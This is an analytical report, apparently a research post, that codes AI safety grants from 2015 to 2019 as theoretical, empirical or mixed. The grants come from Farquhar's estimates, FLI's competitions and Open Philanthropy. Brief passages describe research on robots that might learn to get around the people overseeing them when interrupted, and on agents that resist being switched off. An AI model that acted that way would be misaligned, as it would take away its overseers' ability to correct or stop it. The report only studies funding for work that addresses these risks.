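The same corrections matter more in 2015, when total spending was lower. DeepMind's $0.40m that year covers one and a third researchers, one of whom may have been Orseau. OpenAI's $0.15m is hard to believe, because it is half a researcher's yearly cost and the founders only announced the company in December, about three weeks before the year ended. Dropping OpenAI lowers the empirical share from 30% to 25%, and recoding Orseau as well lowers it to about 11%. On any reasonable reading of the spreadsheet, theory therefore received much more funding than empirical work in 2015.

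Doubling the cost of a researcher, as in the last row of the table, puts spending on experiments ahead at both ends of the range, even though no more experiments are run. Farquhar warns of a tenfold gap in cost between a lightly funded non-profit and OpenAI, but MIRI was not that cheap. Its $1.75m supported seven research fellows at the end of 2016, or $250,000 per fellow including the institute's other costs, which is close to the $300,000 Farquhar assumed for the companies. On Farquhar's assumptions, salaries therefore distort the comparison between MIRI and the companies only slightly. They would distort it much more if $300,000 was far too low for DeepMind and OpenAI, which is quite possible.

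In early 2017, Farquhar thought MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project in technical safety. He wanted more senior researchers to take up "Concrete Problems" and other agendas to add diversity. His view of MIRI fits the spreadsheet reasonably well. MIRI had $1.84m for a single programme, while the money for work on learning systems was divided among three companies and a new university centre. The other 19 university projects averaged only about $0.06m each.

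### Estimates for 2018 and 2019

Farquhar did not extend his spreadsheet, and nobody else seems to have published a comparable list of projects for 2018 or 2019. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the closest figure to a contemporary total. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2020 that the movement put $40 million into potential risks from AI in 2019, about 10% of its $416 million total.

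80,000 Hours calculated the $40m by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, making minor adjustments, and adding a share of other people's donations, so it is not really a figure for 2019. It guessed that these other donations came to $30m a year across all work on the long-term future and on building the movement, and divided them among causes by impression. It described the results as "extremely rough estimates" and had not checked them with the people involved. The AI category also includes strategy and policy, so $40m would be too high for technical work alone even if the total were correct.

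The $40m for 2019 and Farquhar's $9m for 2017 measure different things, so they do not show that spending quadrupled in two years. If a funder awards $9m in 2019 for three years of work, the 80,000 Hours method adds only $3m to its 2019 figure, because it spreads the award over 2017, 2018 and 2019, even though the grant did not exist in the first two years. A list of awards by date would put all $9m in 2019. Farquhar would have tried to place the money in the years when the researchers spent it, mostly 2020 and later if hiring took a while. The 80,000 Hours method is reasonable for smoothing out a few large grants, but it cannot show whether spending was higher in 2018 or 2019.

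Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours puts spending at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017. These appear to be Farquhar's figures, rounded, so they probably don't independently confirm his estimate. The profile's summary gives annual funding as $10 million.

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, uses the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other major funds to chart their AI safety grants from 2014 to 2024, counting only work meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. The total rose by an average of about $13 million a year. That average is not much help for a particular year, because Open Philanthropy often awards several years of money at once, which makes its annual totals uneven. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its mean was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants account for most of the money.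 For 2019, McAleese's discussion of earlier estimates repeats the $40 million figure from 80,000 Hours.

Open Philanthropy gives money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants of its own. To avoid counting this money twice, McAleese left it out of Open Philanthropy's total. The chart also leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donors and everything the companies spent on their own researchers, which McAleese says probably makes it conservative.

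Estimates for 2020 are about the same size. According to McAleese, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimated that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on reducing AI risk that year. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2022, gives a figure of around $50 million. Farquhar's 2016 total of $6.56 million is well below all of these, so the field very probably grew a great deal over the period, but the estimates are too rough and use too many different kinds of measure to calculate a growth rate.

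Totals built from grant databases can be wrong because of how grants are labelled. *Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet of public grants going back to 2012, puts AI in the same category as pandemics and other catastrophic risks. One reader asked why its 2019 total was so different from the 80,000 Hours figure. Its compiler found that Open Philanthropy sometimes gave a grant two nested labels, "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but that the downloadable file kept only one of them. A grant of more than $13m from March 2022 appeared in the file only under "Longtermism". One missing grant of that size would be a third of the 80,000 Hours estimate for a whole year, and it is unclear how many grants from 2018 and 2019 had the same problem.

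Omitting company spending leaves a larger gap and overstates theory's share. In Farquhar's spreadsheet, companies account for about a third of technical spending in 2016 and nearly all spending under the deep reinforcement learning label. Removing them from his 2016 figures leaves $1.85m of theory, $0.05m at CHAI and $1.16m of uncoded university work. The empirical share would then be between 2% and 40%, instead of 35% to 60%. A total for 2018 or 2019 that counts only philanthropic grants has the same gap, except where a funder gave money directly to a company.

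McAleese estimated company spending for a later period by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Anthropic and Conjecture did not exist in 2019, so this total cannot be used for the missing years. McAleese's figures of about $400,000 per researcher for DeepMind and $600,000 for OpenAI suggest that Farquhar's $300,000 may have been low, though salaries may also have risen in the years between the two estimates.

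There is no good figure for university research supported by ordinary science funding. McAleese's estimate for academia in recent years ranges from $220,000, which counts only academics connected to effective altruism, to $64 million, which includes a share of general work on subjects such as robustness and transparency. The best guess was about $1 million in a normal year. Most of the difference between the low and high estimates depends on whose research is counted as safety.

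## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Farquhar left 19 university projects unlabeled, all of which had grants from FLI's 2015 competition. FLI published a summary of every winning project, so anyone can read the summaries and try to sort that money by research type.

### The competition

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million after the Puerto Rico conference. FLI set aside $6 million of it for a first round of grants, open to researchers at universities and other non-profits for projects of up to three years. Nearly 300 applied. FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), puts their total requests at $105 million. Applicants sent short proposals by March, and the finalists sent full ones in May. FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July.

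Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. It had followed the applications closely and thought $6 million was too little to fund all the good ones. FLI also had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use money from the first year only, so the more short projects FLI chose, the more of the later money it would have been unable to commit. The extra grant got around this problem. Open Philanthropy also suggested that some applicants spread their budgets over more years, and many agreed.

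FLI has published several totals for the round: about $7 million in the July announcement, $7.1 million in the annual report, and $6.5 million on its current page about the competition, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant come to $7.19 million, so the higher totals may describe the money available, but FLI does not explain the difference. The listed amounts are what FLI recommended, and the final payments may have differed a little.

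The largest award by far was $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy. Another four awards, $448,807 together, paid for conferences and education:

- $180,000 for workshops on controlling autonomous machines
- $111,757 for CFAR to teach reasoning skills to AI students
- $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted high-school students
- $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and jobs

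Counting these five awards as technical research would be a mistake, and they make up 29% of the money.

### Coding the research projects

The remaining 32 awards were for research projects and total $4.76 million. Applying the three codes to their abstracts, with a fourth group for law, ethics and strategy, gives:

| Code | Projects | Amount | Share of technical money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
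| Theoretical | 8 | $1,362,563 | 36% |
| Empirical | 5 | $535,224 | 14% |
| Mixed | 10 | $1,909,096 | 50% |
| **All technical** | **23** | **$3,806,883** | **100%** |
| Law, ethics or strategy | 9 | $949,140 | – |

Empirical projects therefore received between 14% and 64% of the technical money and made up between 22% and 65% of the technical projects. These ranges are wide because half of the money went to proposals that promised both theory and experiments, or that did not make clear what kind of evidence they would produce.

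The individual codes are below, with awards in thousands of dollars.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Award | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rossi, Padova | Ethical constraints on group decisions, expressed in logic | 275 | Theoretical |
| Ermon, Stanford | Probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy | 250 | Theoretical |
| Fallenstein, MIRI | Formal models of aligned agents | 250 | Theoretical |
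| Parkes, Harvard | Rules that lead self-interested AIs to good outcomes | 200 | Theoretical |
| Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | Verifying AI that controls cars, aircraft and robots | 200 | Theoretical |
| Aiken, Stanford | Proofs that inference programs are correct | 101 | Theoretical |
| Weller, Cambridge | AI agents that police other agents | 50 | Theoretical |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Self-referential agents in proof software | 37 | Theoretical |
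| Steunebrink, IDSIA | Self-improving systems that learn from experience | 197 | Empirical |
| Li, Georgia Tech | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong | 122 | Empirical |
| Rubinstein, Melbourne | Tools for finding weaknesses in learning systems | 99 | Empirical |
| Herd, Colorado | Whether a brain-like network keeps its motives | 98 | Empirical |
| Sotala, Theiss Research | Learning moral concepts with deep learning | 20 | Empirical |
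| Russell, Berkeley | Learning human values with limited computation | 343 | Mixed |
| Liang, Stanford | Learning algorithms that detect their own failures | 255 | Mixed |
| Evans, Oxford | Learning preferences from imperfect choices | 227 | Mixed |
| Conitzer, Duke | Moral judgement from surveys, learning and game theory | 200 | Mixed |
| Dietterich, Oregon State | Acting safely when the unexpected happens | 200 | Mixed |
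| Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their decisions | 200 | Mixed |
| Weld, Washington | Ethical limits for planning algorithms | 200 | Mixed |
| Ziebart, Illinois at Chicago | Cautious prediction in unfamiliar situations | 134 | Mixed |
| Ouyang, Theiss Research | Programs inferred from a user's examples | 100 | Mixed |
| Christiano, Berkeley | Predicting what a human overseer would have done | 50 | Mixed |
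| Wellman, Michigan | Trading algorithms and financial stability | 200 | Strategy |
| Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | 137 | Law, ethics |
| Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | 125 | Ethics |
| Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Which safety work to fund | 120 | Strategy |
| Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for autonomous agents | 117 | Law |
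| Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Paths to superintelligence | 100 | Strategy |
| Webb, Stanford | Tax policy for an automated economy | 76 | Strategy |
| Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | 49 | Strategy |
| Selman, Cornell | Forecasting superhuman AI with complexity theory | 25 | Strategy |

These are one coder's judgements from short public descriptions, and a second coder would certainly change some of them. Ermon's project is a doubtful case because its guarantees come from proofs, but experiments would have to show that the methods are fast enough to be useful. Rossi's is mostly logic but includes some learning of ethical principles. Recoding both as mixed would raise the top of the range, measured in dollars, from 64% to 78%. Recoding Steunebrink's project from empirical to mixed would lower the bottom from 14% to 9%.

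Only Fallenstein's and Ramana Kumar's projects are on agent foundations, and together they received $286,750, or 8% of the technical money. Most of the theoretical money went to mathematics that has little to do with ideal agents, such as verifying aircraft software. Deep learning also received little. Only Li's and Sotala's published summaries make it the main object of study, and their awards total $141,642, or 4% of the technical money.

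The way the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the competition probably explains some of this. FLI asked for AI whose benefits were "guaranteed", and the first computer science topic on its list was how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. Researchers at companies could not apply. Open Philanthropy says FLI told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and suspects that the low budgets drove away some strong applicants from leading institutions. It suggests this may partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented". The list of winners is therefore weak evidence of what academics wanted to study.

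The funders also had personal ties to applicants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the original account of Open Philanthropy's decision, discloses that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts and that five applicants had been employees or associates of FHI. MIRI received 6% of the research money, less than one would expect if these ties had strongly favoured it.

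### Four of the projects

MIRI's $250,000 project, led by Benja Fallenstein, is clearly theory. Fallenstein planned to build toy mathematical models of the problems that powerful AI would raise and "see how they behave", a phrase that a coder skimming the summary might take to mean an experiment. The summary compares these models to the one that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote down for a multistage rocket in 1903, long before anyone could build one. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) gives the example of designing an agent that lets people switch it off, the problem that Soares and colleagues had worked on in 2015.

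The publications from this grant include the work on logical induction and a proof by Andrew Critch about programs that cooperate with each other. Earlier proofs had assumed idealised agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that could always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Critch's proof covers programs that could run on a real computer. In another paper, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that agents who each maximise their own expected score can come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists often have to assume that agents reach such an equilibrium. None of these results depends on training a system.

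Alex Aiken's $100,813 project at Stanford, *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, is theoretical for a different reason. AI software often works tolerably well even when it contains a mistake, so a programmer who looks at the output may not notice the mistake. To address this, Aiken proposed to write several inference algorithms, which update beliefs about uncertain quantities when new evidence arrives, and to formally prove that each one is correct.

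What counts as correct depends on the algorithm. The junction tree algorithm computes exact probabilities, so a proof has to show that they are right. Gibbs sampling estimates probabilities from random samples, and any finite number of samples will usually give a slightly wrong answer, so a proof has to cover what happens as the number of samples grows. The project is theoretical because its main claim is that the programs match their specifications, and the evidence for that is a proof. Aiken's team would also produce working software, so someone classifying the project might call it empirical if they equated theory with having no code. The programs were ordinary ones that people were already using, so the complaint that early safety research was too far removed from real systems doesn't really apply.

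Owain Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on inferring people's preferences from their actions. Most methods assumed that people choose the action that best satisfies their preferences. If someone wants to finish a report but spends the evening watching television, a system built on this assumption will infer that the person cares more about television than the report. Evans wanted algorithms that account for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning, so that they could infer what people prefer even when they act against it. An article from the Future of Life Institute describes the worry that a system that cannot do this may never be able to tell good behaviour from bad.

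Evans's project is an example of mixed work. The algorithms need a formal model of the mistakes people make, and Evans also planned to study the theoretical question of whether this approach could ever capture all of a person's values. A coder could reasonably treat the model as the main result. But Evans also promised to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare their conclusions with people's own accounts of their preferences, and another coder could say the method is worth little without that test. Neither part has clear priority in the abstract.

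The fourth project, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, took a side in the dispute. Bas Steunebrink received $196,650 to study AI systems that improve themselves, and the abstract gives three objections to relying on proofs for this:

- Proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world badly.
- A system that changes itself only when it can prove the change is safe will gradually lose trust in its successors.
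- Finding a useful change that one can also prove safe takes enormous foresight or an impossibly long search.

The second objection comes from mathematical logic. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor will also act on proofs, so the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong proof system cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. The agent can therefore fully trust only a successor that uses a weaker system, and that successor has the same problem with its own successor.

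Steunebrink's alternative was to have the system make very small, reversible changes, test each one against experience, and keep those that work. An article from the Future of Life Institute describes a system that starts from a small "seed" of code and learns from teachers, while researchers watch for bad behaviour and correct it early, when little can go wrong. FLI was also paying Ramana Kumar at Cambridge to implement partial solutions to the same logical problem, so the round funded both work to repair the proof-based approach and work to replace it.

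Steunebrink's project looks empirical from its abstract, because the safety of the method depends on testing systems as they learn. That classification is less certain because two of the project's publications, "Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory" and "About Understanding", sound conceptual from their titles. The other projects' codes also rest on proposals, so they could be uncertain for the same reason.

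### Narrowing the 2016 spending figures

Of the 23 technical projects, 19 are uncoded in Farquhar's spreadsheet. Of the other four, Fallenstein's and Ramana Kumar's already counted as theory, and Farquhar had filed Conitzer's and Parkes's under ethics and strategy. By award amount, the 19 uncoded projects are 28% theoretical, 17% empirical and 55% mixed. Farquhar applied the same spending schedule to every grant, so his 2016 figure of $1.16m divides in the same proportions, into about $0.33m of theory, $0.20m of experiments and $0.64m of mixed work.

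This coding narrows the range for the empirical share of all technical spending in 2016 from 35–60% to 40–53%. The next table gives the ranges before and after the coding under the main alternative assumptions about company spending. Its last row is new and combines both corrections to the DeepMind estimate with the higher cost per researcher.

| Assumption about company spending | Before coding | After coding |
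| --- | --- | --- |
| Farquhar's figures as they stand | 35–60% | 40–53% |
| Orseau's work was theoretical | 29–54% | 33–47% |
| Three DeepMind hires worked only two months | 27–55% | 32–47% |
| Orseau theoretical and hires for two months | 19–48% | 24–40% |
| Company researchers cost $600,000 each | 52–70% | 55–65% |
| Both DeepMind corrections and $600,000 each | 30–53% | 34–46% |

It is still unclear from Farquhar's own figures whether theory or experiments received more money. Experiments would reach half only if about three quarters of the mixed money were empirical. But if either correction to the DeepMind estimate is right, theory received more at both ends of the range, which was not true before. With both corrections, this holds even if company researchers cost twice as much as Farquhar assumed.

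That conclusion is fairly fragile, because treating Ermon's and Rossi's projects as mixed would add three to five percentage points to the top of each range. Theory would then be clearly ahead only if both corrections were applied and Farquhar's original cost were used. Theory probably received more money than experiments in 2016, but the margin may have been small. If the complaint is specifically about agent foundations, the coding adds nothing to MIRI's share, since none of the 19 projects belongs to that programme.

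### Open Philanthropy's review

About a year and a half after the projects started, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results and reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These counts can overstate what the grants produced. FLI's competition page lists 43 publications, presumably the same ones, which include working papers and technical reports as well as conference papers. One of the reports is from 2013, two years before the grants.

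In its review, Open Philanthropy noted that many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, which it found surprisingly low and less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. The full list of awards shows a similar pattern, with the 32 research projects averaging about $149,000, or $50,000 a year if spread over three years. A grant of this size might pay for only part of a student's time, so a count of funded projects would greatly overstate how many people were working on safety.

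About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line before Open Philanthropy added its $1,186,000, which would pay for almost exactly eight research projects of average size. FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The review doesn't name the eight projects, so it is impossible to say whether the extra money went to theory or experiments.

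Dario Amodei, one of the funder's advisers and later first author of "Concrete Problems", sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy thinks these four would probably have been rejected without his support.

Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, rated the projects but had low confidence in his ratings. He thought four were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

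The review also says that Open Philanthropy had become more worried about academics who describe a project as safety research but continue what they were already doing. FLI had tried to prevent this by stating in its call for proposals that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for ordinary science funding. But a 200-word abstract is easy to adapt, and reviewers cannot easily tell what an applicant would have done without the grant.

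If this happened often, the round paid for less new safety research than its total suggests. The effect on the empirical share is hard to guess, because verification and image recognition were both established fields, and a researcher in either could have added a paragraph about safety to an existing plan. Fallenstein's project is the least likely to be relabelled work from another field, since MIRI existed to study this problem, so removing relabelled projects would tend to increase agent foundations' share of the remainder. However, MIRI might well have done much of the same research without FLI's money.

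### The 2018 round

FLI held a second competition in 2018, again with Musk's money, and made ten grants worth $2.0 million in total. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, quotes FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna as saying that this round focused more narrowly on AGI safety and strategy. The abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* allow the same coding:

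| Code | Grants | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical | Hutter ($276,000), Hernández-Orallo ($220,000), Miller ($78,289) | $574,289 |
| Empirical | Sadigh ($250,000), Evans ($225,000), Stone ($200,000) | $675,000 |
| Mixed | Tenenbaum ($150,000), Ermon ($100,000) | $250,000 |
| Strategy | Dafoe ($276,000), Han ($224,747) | $500,747 |

Between 45% and 62% of the technical money went to empirical work, compared with 14% to 64% in 2015. The bottom of the range rose partly because several applicants now said plainly that they would collect data from people. Dorsa Sadigh planned to learn people's differing preferences by asking them to compare options, and Peter Stone planned to teach agents morality through feedback from human teammates.

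Theory about ideal agents also received a larger share of the money. Marcus Hutter's grant was for extending a mathematical theory of a perfectly general agent to the problem of controlling a superintelligent one. It alone made up 18% of the technical money, more than twice the share of agent foundations in 2015. But a single decision can change these percentages considerably, because there were only eight technical grants. Evans's second grant was for testing whether people, standing in for future AI systems, can solve hard problems by splitting them into many small, mostly independent tasks. Most of its data would come from people working without any learning system, so a strict coder might classify it as mixed, which would lower the bottom of the range to 30%.

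## Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research, 2015–2019

In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund FLI's competition, but FLI's review panel picked the winners. From August 2016 Open Philanthropy chose technical safety projects itself and published pages about them, giving the amount, the purpose and often the arguments for and against. These records run to the end of 2019, well after Farquhar's project list ends. They include a long assessment of MIRI's research, which Open Philanthropy funded despite doubting its value.

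### The grants

Between August 2016 and December 2019, Open Philanthropy made at least 18 awards of $100,000 or more for technical research, worth $56.4 million together:

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Years | Code | Stated purpose or reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aug 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 | Theoretical | Its research might be better than it looked; credit for early work |
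| Aug 2016 | CHAI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 | Mixed | Establish safety as an academic field |
| Mar 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 | Uncoded | A partnership, with a board seat |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 | Empirical | Train students, solve technical problems, build the field |
| Jul 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) | $2,400,000 | 4 | Mixed | Draw a leading deep-learning group into safety |
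| Jul 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $403,890 | 2* | Mixed | Support its work with CHAI |
| Oct 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 | Theoretical | A very favourable outside review |
| Oct 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 | Empirical | Get top researchers and their students working on safety |
| May 2018 | Seven PhD students | $1,245,000 | 5 | Mixed | Support promising researchers and form a community |
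| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | 1–3 | Mixed | An important and neglected approach |
| 2018 | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramer, Stanford | $100,000 | 1* | Empirical | A strong student working on machine-learning security |
| Nov 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 | Empirical | Make learning systems more robust and interpretable |
| Feb 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 | Theoretical | Much the same as before |
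| May 2019 | Eight PhD students | $2,325,000 | 5 | Mixed | As for the 2018 students |
| Nov 2019 | CHAI, Berkeley | $200,000 | 2 | Mixed | Pay for students and postdocs |
| Nov 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | 2 | Mixed | Continue its research |
| 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | 2 | Mixed | Machine-learning researchers and other support for CHAI |
| Dec 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 | Mixed | Pay for students in several areas of machine learning |

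\* Assumed.

The table omits another award to BERI, made in January 2019, which Open Philanthropy mentions without giving the amount. It also omits a $25,000 planning grant to Liang and a $6,771 workshop grant, both too small to matter here, and awards for strategy, including general support for FHI and $55 million for a centre at Georgetown University.

Some amounts changed after the award. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists $1,135,000 for the first group of PhD fellowships, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists $1,245,000 and notes that future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. The 2019 total for MIRI includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November.

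### Coding the grants

In the clearest case of empirical work, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan proposed to give real robots badly specified objectives and study what they learned to do. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might empty the container first to make the job easier. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot learning to grasp objects came to prefer rubber erasers overwhelmingly because it had found early on how to pick them up.

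Levine and Dragan also planned to interrupt robots in the middle of a task, or physically guide them, to see whether the robots would learn to get around the people overseeing them. Theorists had predicted that they would, including Dragan, who had co-written a mathematical analysis of an agent with an off switch. The experiments were meant to test how far such predictions held for the robots of the time.

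The code for Liang's grant is less certain. The four possible topics were resistance to adversarial attacks, verifying the implementation of learning systems, getting systems to recognise their own uncertainty, and specifying goals in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy reports Liang's view that "empirically verifiable progress" was possible on all four, so empirical is the better code, but verification might well produce proofs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018) describes Abbeel and Tamar's project briefly but in enough detail to code. They would apply generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, to image classifiers and other learning systems.

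Most of the mixed grants are coded that way because the funder deliberately left the research open. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), Yoshua Bengio, the head of MILA, could drop the projects already proposed and choose others. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about the proposed projects, but it expected the grant to be worthwhile even if Bengio carried them out as written, partly because many of the best machine-learning researchers passed through the lab. It would probably not renew the grant, though, if at least half the money went to directions it found unpromising. MILA's work was most likely experimental, but that is a guess based on the lab's reputation.

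Open Philanthropy (2016) listed possible topics for CHAI, including inferring human values from text and video and the properties of ideal value systems. A coder could put the first under experiments and the second under theory. BERI's grants get the same code as CHAI's because BERI is a non-profit that supports CHAI. Steinhardt's grant covers robustness, value learning and combining people's preferences, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019). Researchers can study all three through experiments or theory.

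Ought was a new non-profit that wanted to split difficult thinking into parts that people and machine-learning systems could share, much like Evans's project under FLI's 2018 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020), which also reproduces the two earlier awards, describes a plan to start with conceptual research and prototypes and become more empirical later. Open Philanthropy didn't expect many academic publications from the 2018 grant and would have considered any a bonus. A count of papers could therefore miss Ought's work even if the project went well.

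The fellowships went to 15 students with very different interests. Going by their short biographies, about six did empirical work, one did theory and eight did a mix of the two. Ruth Fong did empirical work on the internal representations of deep networks. Lydia Liu, a member of the 2019 class (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019), worked on the theoretical foundations of reliable learning algorithms. Felix Berkenkamp did mixed work, aiming for robots that learn safely with theoretical guarantees.

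Some fellows' research would not count as safety work under Riedel and Deibel's rule. Noam Brown had built a program that beat top professionals at poker, and Aidan Gomez was trying to scale networks towards trillions of parameters. Open Philanthropy chose the fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI and gave them wide freedom over what to study. The fellowships still count as safety funding because of the funder's motive.

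This report counts all three MIRI grants as theoretical research, as Farquhar did with MIRI's budget in his estimate. This slightly overstates funding for theoretical research, because MIRI (2016) announced the first grant as support for both its agent foundations and machine-learning agendas.

### The OpenAI grant

The $30 million grant to OpenAI is 53% of the money in the table, and there is no sound way to code it by research type. It was general support of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", and that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI.

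OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement in response. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to influence the outcome far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. It also expected to learn more by working closely with such a company than by backing any particular line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for analysis of policy problems, and for good basic research.

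Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI therefore bought influence over the company, and the share spent on safety experiments is unknown. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $0.45 million on safety in 2016, less than a twentieth of what the grant would provide each year. OpenAI's safety team later grew, but other donors also funded the company, so even a full budget would not show whose money paid which researchers.

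The grant also involved close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### The empirical share

Excluding grants to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy made 17 grants worth $26.4 million: $6.9 million for theory, $4.0 million for experiments and $15.5 million for mixed work. The next table shows the empirical share of grants and of dollars under different assumptions about OpenAI.

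| Measure | Total | Empirical share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of grants, without OpenAI | 17 | 24–82% |
| Number of grants, with OpenAI as mixed | 18 | 22–83% |
| Dollars, without OpenAI | $26.4m | 15–74% |
| Dollars, with a tenth of OpenAI's grant as experiments | $29.4m | 24–77% |
| Dollars, with all of OpenAI's grant as experiments | $56.4m | 60–88% |
| Dollars, with all of OpenAI's grant as mixed | $56.4m | 7–88% |

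OpenAI barely affects the count of grants, but the result in dollars depends on how much of its $30 million paid for safety experiments. If all of it did, experiments received most of the money however the mixed grants are coded. If about $18.3 million did, experiments would still be ahead at the low bound. But nothing on the grant page suggests the figure was close to that, and including money for general AI research would repeat the mistake of counting DARPA's explainable AI programme as safety work. Leaving OpenAI out is more sensible, although this must omit some real safety experiments.

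The range of 15–74% is too wide to show whether theory or experiments received more money. Each would receive half of the total if about 41% of the mixed money went to theory and 59% to experiments. CHAI and BERI account for 44% of the mixed money, so this would happen if, for example, two thirds of their share and a fifth of the rest went to theory. That is possible, since CHAI did a good deal of formal work, but experiments would be ahead if CHAI did somewhat less theory than that, or if OpenAI did even a modest amount of safety research.

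Coding other grants differently affects the range less than the treatment of CHAI does. Treating Liang's grant as mixed lowers the bottom of the range to 10%. Coding the fellows individually, with equal shares of the money, changes the range to 21–73%, and excluding the fellowships changes it to 18–70%. If a third of MIRI's money were counted as mixed because of its machine-learning agenda, the top would rise to 83%.

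Agent foundations received a much larger share of the money here than in FLI's first competition, where it received 8% of the technical money. MIRI received $6.90 million, or 26% of Open Philanthropy's technical money outside OpenAI. This was almost the same as the $6.86 million for CHAI and BERI combined, and well above the $4.03 million for all four clearly empirical grants. The clearly theoretical money all went to one institute as general support, while most of the machine-learning money went to university groups that were free to change their plans, which makes it harder to code. Counting only grants with a clear code would therefore make Open Philanthropy appear to have favoured theory.

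### Spreading the grants over their terms

The grants lasted one to five years, so the year of an award may not show when researchers did the work. The following table compares the amounts awarded each year with the same amounts spread evenly over each grant's term, in millions of dollars. The spread starts in the month of the award, except for Liang's grant, which began in July 2017. The calculation also assumes that Ought's first grant lasted two years, that Boneh and Tramer's started in July and that BERI's second started in November. The other totals exclude OpenAI, which has its own column.

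| Year | Awarded | Empirical share of awards | Spread | Empirical share of spread | OpenAI, spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 6.06 | 0–92% | 0.67 | 0–69% | 0.00 |
| 2017 | 9.34 | 30–60% | 2.37 | 11–75% | 8.33 |
| 2018 | 3.02 | 41–100% | 4.31 | 19–71% | 10.00 |
| 2019 | 7.99 | 0–67% | 6.42 | 18–62% | 10.00 |
| After 2019 | – | – | 12.63 | 15–81% | 1.67 |

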